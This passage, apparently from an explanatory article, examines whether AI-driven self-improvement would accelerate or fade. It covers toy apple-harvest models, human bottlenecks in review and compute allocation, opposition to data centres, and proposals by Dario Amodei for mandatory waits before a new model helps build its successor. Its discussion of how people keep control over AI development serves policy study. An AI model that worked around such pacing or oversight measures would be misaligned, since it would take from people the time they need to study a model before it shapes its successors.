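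Some of the apples may help to build that AI. Suppose every metre of the tree holds 100 apples, and the first harvest of 100 raises the AI's reach by 80 centimetres. The next harvest is then 80 apples. If each apple keeps adding the same height, the following harvests are 64 and 51, and the total never exceeds 500. If the first harvest instead raised the reach by 1.2 metres, the next harvests would be 120, 144 and 173, and they would keep growing. The outcome again depends on whether each round of improvement produces a larger one.

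Early gains would look the same whether self-improvement kept accelerating or lost strength. Anthropic's recent acceleration could therefore be a one-off gain from improvements that people never had time to make, such as Claude's 800 fixes to one class of errors. To find out, researchers would need to track the gains from one model to the next. Smaller gains from each new model, despite more computing power, would support the view that self-improvement loses strength as the easiest improvements run out.

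Forethought replies that its estimates of *r* already allow for ideas getting harder to find, because they use decades of data from a period when researchers were using up the easy ideas. This is a good answer if AI can work on the same range of problems as people, but if it can solve only the easier ones, data on human research tell us little about how soon it will run out of them.

### Limits set by people

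AI can also move the bottleneck to work that people still do. As AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking may hold up the rest. Human code review at Anthropic is an early example.

Better AI could take over much of the reviewing, but companies may want people to keep making some decisions. Lambert expects that people will still control how a laboratory divides its chips. A trial that costs less than a million dollars a day may need little discussion, but he doubts that any company would give AI free use of billions of dollars' worth of computing. Other tasks involve people outside the company. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

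Local opposition to data centres can limit the supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues, citing The Economist, report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, a small amount next to the nearly $700 billion that the largest cloud companies planned to invest in 2026 alone. Such opposition would slow progress most while self-improvement still depends on adding chips, and would do less to stop an acceleration that came from software alone.

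Governments could also slow the feedback directly. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that a much stronger new model should have to wait 60 to 90 days before it helps build the next one. Anthropic already has a 14-day rule for new models that advance the frontier, except for safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require the longer wait and let a qualified agency extend it. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it influences its successors.

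The effect of a 90-day wait would depend on how long training takes. It would lengthen the cycle from about 210 days to 300 if a model takes seven months to train, but from 30 days to 120 if training takes only a month. So the rule would have little effect at today's pace and a large one during an intelligence explosion. Older models could keep doing research during the wait, which would make up some of the lost time.

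A minimum wait would also rule out infinite growth, which Ord found possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. But it wouldn't limit how much each model could improve on the last. If efficiency quadrupled in each of three rounds a year, it would still grow 64-fold a year, well above even Epoch AI's estimate of the current pace.

Amodei's earlier plan, from September, came closer to limiting the size of the steps. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints where a model that had reached a certain level of ability could not advance without evidence of specific safety properties. How much this slowed progress would depend on how long the evidence took to produce. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presented his proposals for legislation in November as a minimum.

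Anthropic chose to postpone pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay, because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that a compulsory wait would give unchecked regulators too much power and favour companies that can afford large legal teams. Foreign competition is another obstacle. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and four 90-day waits add up to nearly a year. American companies would lose less than that because their older models would keep working, but the rule would be much easier to maintain if Chinese developers followed it too.
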